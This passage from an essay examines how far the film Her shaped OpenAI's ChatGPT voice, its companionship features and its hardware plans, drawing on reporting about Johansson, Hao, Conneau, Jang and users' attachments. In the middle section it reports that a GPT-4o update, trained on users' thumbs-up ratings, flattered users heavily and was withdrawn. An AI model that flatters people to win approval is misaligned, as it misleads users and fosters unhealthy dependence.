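Johansson does not appear to have sued. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks forecasts made on the *All-In* podcast, found lawyers' letters but no report of a lawsuit or settlement as of November 2025. It is a weak source on its own, but it cites legal analyses from late 2024 that also say she had not filed a case. *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* (Nolan, 2026) says Altman had become "embroiled in a legal fight" with her, which overstates the dispute, since as far as anyone has reported it went no further than letters. Adam Bhala Lough, the director who deepfaked Altman, made a stronger claim, justifying the deepfake by saying "he did this to her".

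*Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* (Berger, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Johansson told *The New York Times* she had avoided the debate about AI and was angry to find herself "wrapped up" in it. Asked whether Altman would make a good Marvel villain, she replied, "I guess he would — maybe with a robotic arm." She also said deepfake pornography could ruin someone's whole life. Members of Congress had invited her to testify that June.

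Johansson's statement in May 2024 called for legislation to protect individuals. The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor in a dispute with its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, over how to regulate AI (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*).

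## Does Her explain what OpenAI set out to build?

Altman acknowledged in 2023 that *Her* helped inspire ChatGPT's conversational interface. Some critics go further and argue that the film guided OpenAI's whole strategy, and some that the company wanted users to fall in love with ChatGPT as Theodore falls in love with Samantha. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a company could take an interface idea from a film without basing its strategy on it, or plan to build a personal assistant without wanting users to fall in love with it.

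### The critics' case

Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI, makes the most serious version of this argument. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Hao argues that nobody has settled what AGI would be, so people at OpenAI "use pop culture as the way to describe and put a shape to" it, as quoted in Film Stories. If she is right, *Her* gave the company a picture of the finished product, which would explain why Altman kept citing the film as the thing to build.

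Hao's reporting is good evidence that the goal was vague. In the podcast interview *Empires of AI With Karen Hao* (Better Offline, 2025), she recalls that two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, could not tell her what AGI would look like or what they would want it to do when she asked them in 2019. She also found that employees disagreed about what AGI was and what it would mean for it to benefit everyone.

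Hao has given less evidence that the film filled the gap. Her published remarks about *Her* include no date or example. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she makes the same argument about the undefined goal without mentioning the film, and says that OpenAI could mould the technology into whatever was "most convenient for them". That could mean whatever was profitable as easily as whatever matched a favourite story. She also quotes OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". That definition covers tasks like sorting Theodore's email but not the AI's love for him.

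Hao's description of Altman also complicates her claim. She told Better Offline that what he says depends more on what his listener needs to hear than on what he believes, and that nobody she interviewed could fully explain his beliefs. He may therefore have cited *Her* to excite engineers or investors quickly. Citing it could still have influenced what OpenAI built, whatever he privately thought of the film.

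Film Stories takes Hao's account further, arguing that OpenAI treats a story about human connection as "a pitch deck for their preferred tech utopia". In its view, Altman wants to sell an assistant, confidante and erotic partner that spares users the trouble of dealing with other people. It points out that such a pitch would have to ignore parts of the film, including the scenes in which Theodore walks through crowds of people who mutter into their earpieces and never look at one another. Lambert made a similar complaint in Interconnects after the GPT-4o demonstration, writing that "we are intentionally marching toward this reality".

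Some evidence links the film to OpenAI's strategy. The Decoder, a technology site, says Altman has cited Samantha as an inspiration for AI systems that take action as well as chat. It also notes that the press first reported in late September 2023 that he planned to make a voice-operated device with Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. Altman praised *Her* at Dreamforce and first approached Johansson within weeks of that report, so he was thinking about the film, ChatGPT's voice and new hardware at about the same time.

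### Is the film a warning?

Many people who mocked Altman's post assumed that *Her* is a dystopia. In TIME's summary, they saw the film as exploring "the hollowness of falling in love with an AI" that cannot feel love or return it. Vanity Fair's *Tracing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Love for Scarlett Johansson’s AI Romance Her* relays *Wired*'s plea to rewatch the film "all the way through".

The best evidence for a dark reading is how Samantha is created. The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (2023) points out that the operating system asks Theodore a few questions and then produces the woman of his dreams. She flatters him and finds him exciting because her makers programmed her to. Theodore half suspects this, telling Amy that he turns Samantha on "unless she's faking it".

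But the film portrays Samantha much more favourably than the word "dystopia" suggests. According to Film Stories, *Wired* itself called the film a modern fairy tale on its tenth anniversary because of its optimism about a clean, cosy future with chatbots. Film Stories also finds Jonze even-handed about AI and unwilling to judge Theodore. Jonze told *The Guardian* in 2013 that people's feelings about relationships and technology "are often contradictory". Samantha helps Theodore, and he ends the film better able to face other people.

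So Altman could have understood *Her* correctly and still liked what he saw in it. A narrower objection is that Samantha's effect on Theodore depends partly on her leaving, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to copy that part of the story. Theodore writes honestly to Catherine and goes to find Amy only after Samantha leaves.

Chatbots also influenced the film. According to The Conversation, which describes a "sci-fi feedback loop" between films and technology, Jonze got the idea from a version of ALICE, a chatbot with the personality of a young woman. Some of the likeness between ChatGPT and Samantha may therefore come from earlier chatbots that influenced both. The Conversation also says there is "little doubt" that *Her* influenced OpenAI's developers, but it bases this on Altman's post and one of OpenAI's promotional videos, which are weaker evidence than the developers'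 own testimony.

### What the builders said

Alexis Conneau led the research team behind ChatGPT's voice. When he left in September 2024, he posted that he had been on "an amazing journey at @OpenAI building #Her". Goldman (2024) reports in *Ilya Sutskever hired him to create ChatGPT’s voice at OpenAI* that Conneau denied OpenAI had meant to mimic Johansson but said, "Obviously the movie Her has been an inspiration." He added that the harm an AI relationship does in the film was "something that we should probably avoid".

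Conneau gave that interview to promote WaveForms, his new voice company, so he had a reason to link his work to a famous film. Still, he had led the work, and his answer agrees with Altman's at Dreamforce. The two answers together make it hard to doubt that *Her* influenced the interface.

Conneau's account of how the project began fits less well with the idea that OpenAI had been trying to build Samantha all along. He was a researcher at Facebook when he emailed Sutskever. Over dinner they discussed what sound could add to OpenAI's models, and the company hired him to start the voice project. "Nobody was working on this at the time," he told Goldman, because it was so difficult. If *Her* had been OpenAI's plan since 2015, somebody would probably have been working on speech before Conneau arrived, though the company could have had a talking companion in mind for years and waited until the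 technology was ready.

Conneau wants machines to respond to feelings. WaveForms' stated aim was "emotional general intelligence", and one of his examples was a tutor that detects frustration in a student's voice and becomes more patient. Such a tutor could work without making anyone fall in love with it, but people become attached more easily to a machine that detects how they feel.

Joanne Jang told The Washington Post that she had begun working on ChatGPT's manner long before the voice auditions of May 2023. She wanted its "cheerleader" reply to requests for a girlfriend to set clear boundaries but let the user down gently. OpenAI had foreseen Theodore's situation and written a refusal for it. In her June 2025 essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Jang wrote that ChatGPT should by default be warm and helpful without trying to form emotional bonds with users.

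She was defending her own work, but her testimony is still good evidence of what OpenAI intended. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do once users formed those bonds anyway.

### When users fell in love

Some users soon fell in love with ChatGPT. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) describes a nursing student, Ayrin, whose ChatGPT boyfriend, Leo, called her "my Queen" and comforted her after a co-worker showed her pornography on a night shift. Their relationship was mostly text, so she did not need a voice like Samantha's to fall in love. The resemblance between Sky and Johansson therefore cannot be the main cause of attachments like hers.

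Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Advanced Voice Mode inspired OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT by text or voice. The results, published in March 2025, showed that people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, whether they used text or voice. The trial did not show that heavy use had made them lonely, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

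That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal had weakened its safeguards against flattery.

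People tend to approve of answers that please them, so a model trained on their approval learns to give pleasing answers. The result can resemble Samantha as The Ringer describes her, even if nobody at OpenAI was thinking about her.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* describes users, many of them women, who grieved for AI partners that no longer sounded like themselves or tried to move them to another company's chatbot. One wrote a goodbye letter to a partner named Drift. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman wrote that month that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technologies. He had bet in May 2024 that people would not all fall in love with ChatGPT, and they had not, but he now treated attachment as a real problem.

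He also spoke about the money to be made from it. When the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him that August to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, he said OpenAI had not "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet". Elon Musk's company xAI had released a flirtatious animated companion a few weeks earlier. Altman told reporters the same month that other companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" and that OpenAI would not.

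Two months later he seemed to loosen that position. On 14 October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and would act like a friend if a user wanted it to, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". This did not strictly contradict his earlier position, since letting adults request erotic writing is different from selling them a virtual girlfriend, but it would have made sexual relationships with ChatGPT easier. OpenAI postponed the change to early 2026, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had been shelved indefinitely.

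OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, was colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged relationships like those they had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that every model can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

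These decisions suggest that OpenAI did not want its users to fall in love with ChatGPT. It wrote a refusal before launch, studied dependence and eventually made its models discourage it. But it did want people to keep coming back, and when subscribers demanded GPT-4o, it sold them access for another six months. The fairest criticism is that OpenAI encouraged qualities people fall in love with, such as warmth and attentiveness, and was slow to deal with the consequences.

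### Memory, hardware and money

The claim about strategy is stronger if it is based on Samantha's role as an assistant, leaving the romance aside. She knows Theodore's correspondence, remembers what he tells her and acts for him. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Altman said he was excited about AI systems that get to know people over their lives. People can now also give ChatGPT tasks by voice.

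OpenAI's hardware plans also resemble the film. In May 2025 the company announced that it was buying Ive's start-up, io Products, for $6.5 billion. By that November Ive and Altman had a prototype, which they discussed with Laurene Powell Jobs in an interview summarised in MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device That's Playful, Bite Worthy* (2025). Altman said users would come to trust the device and that it would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life", a description that would also fit Samantha.

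In July 2026, Bloomberg reported more details, citing unnamed people familiar with the project. The first device would be a speaker with no screen, but with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*, writes that OpenAI wanted it to feel like "the physical manifestation of ChatGPT". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, adds that it might use sensors and personal data to act without being asked, and that OpenAI planned to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report on its shape and price.

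OpenAI's speaker, a screenless companion that would listen, see and take the initiative, resembles Samantha, but it would sit in the home and move, while she has no body. It has at least as much in common with Amazon's Echo, the speaker that brought the Alexa assistant into homes in 2014. In 2011, two years before *Her* came out, Apple had put Siri on the iPhone, a talking assistant that had a woman's voice in its American version. Any company adding speech to a chatbot could have learned from these products.

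OpenAI also has a business reason to make hardware. Its models no longer clearly lead the field, and most people reach ChatGPT through phones and computers that other companies control. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) argues that an OpenAI device would give people a reason to stay with the company even when its models are no better than its rivals', and would keep competitors from cutting off its access to customers. Anshel Sag, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks the company is "being forced to build hardware" to control how people use its products. Memory also helps keep customers, since an assistant that has learned someone's habits is harder to replace.

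Ive seems to have his own reasons. Clive Grinyer, a friend of his for decades, told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone did to people. Altman has described the new device as less distracting than a phone. In *Her*, though, talking to a computer without a screen doesn't make the crowds around Theodore more sociable.

Altman's own words suggest that the film helped him imagine these products, but it is much harder to find a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without it. Competition explains the device and the memory feature at least as well as the film does. The film is the most natural explanation for OpenAI's request that Johansson voice ChatGPT, but she declined.
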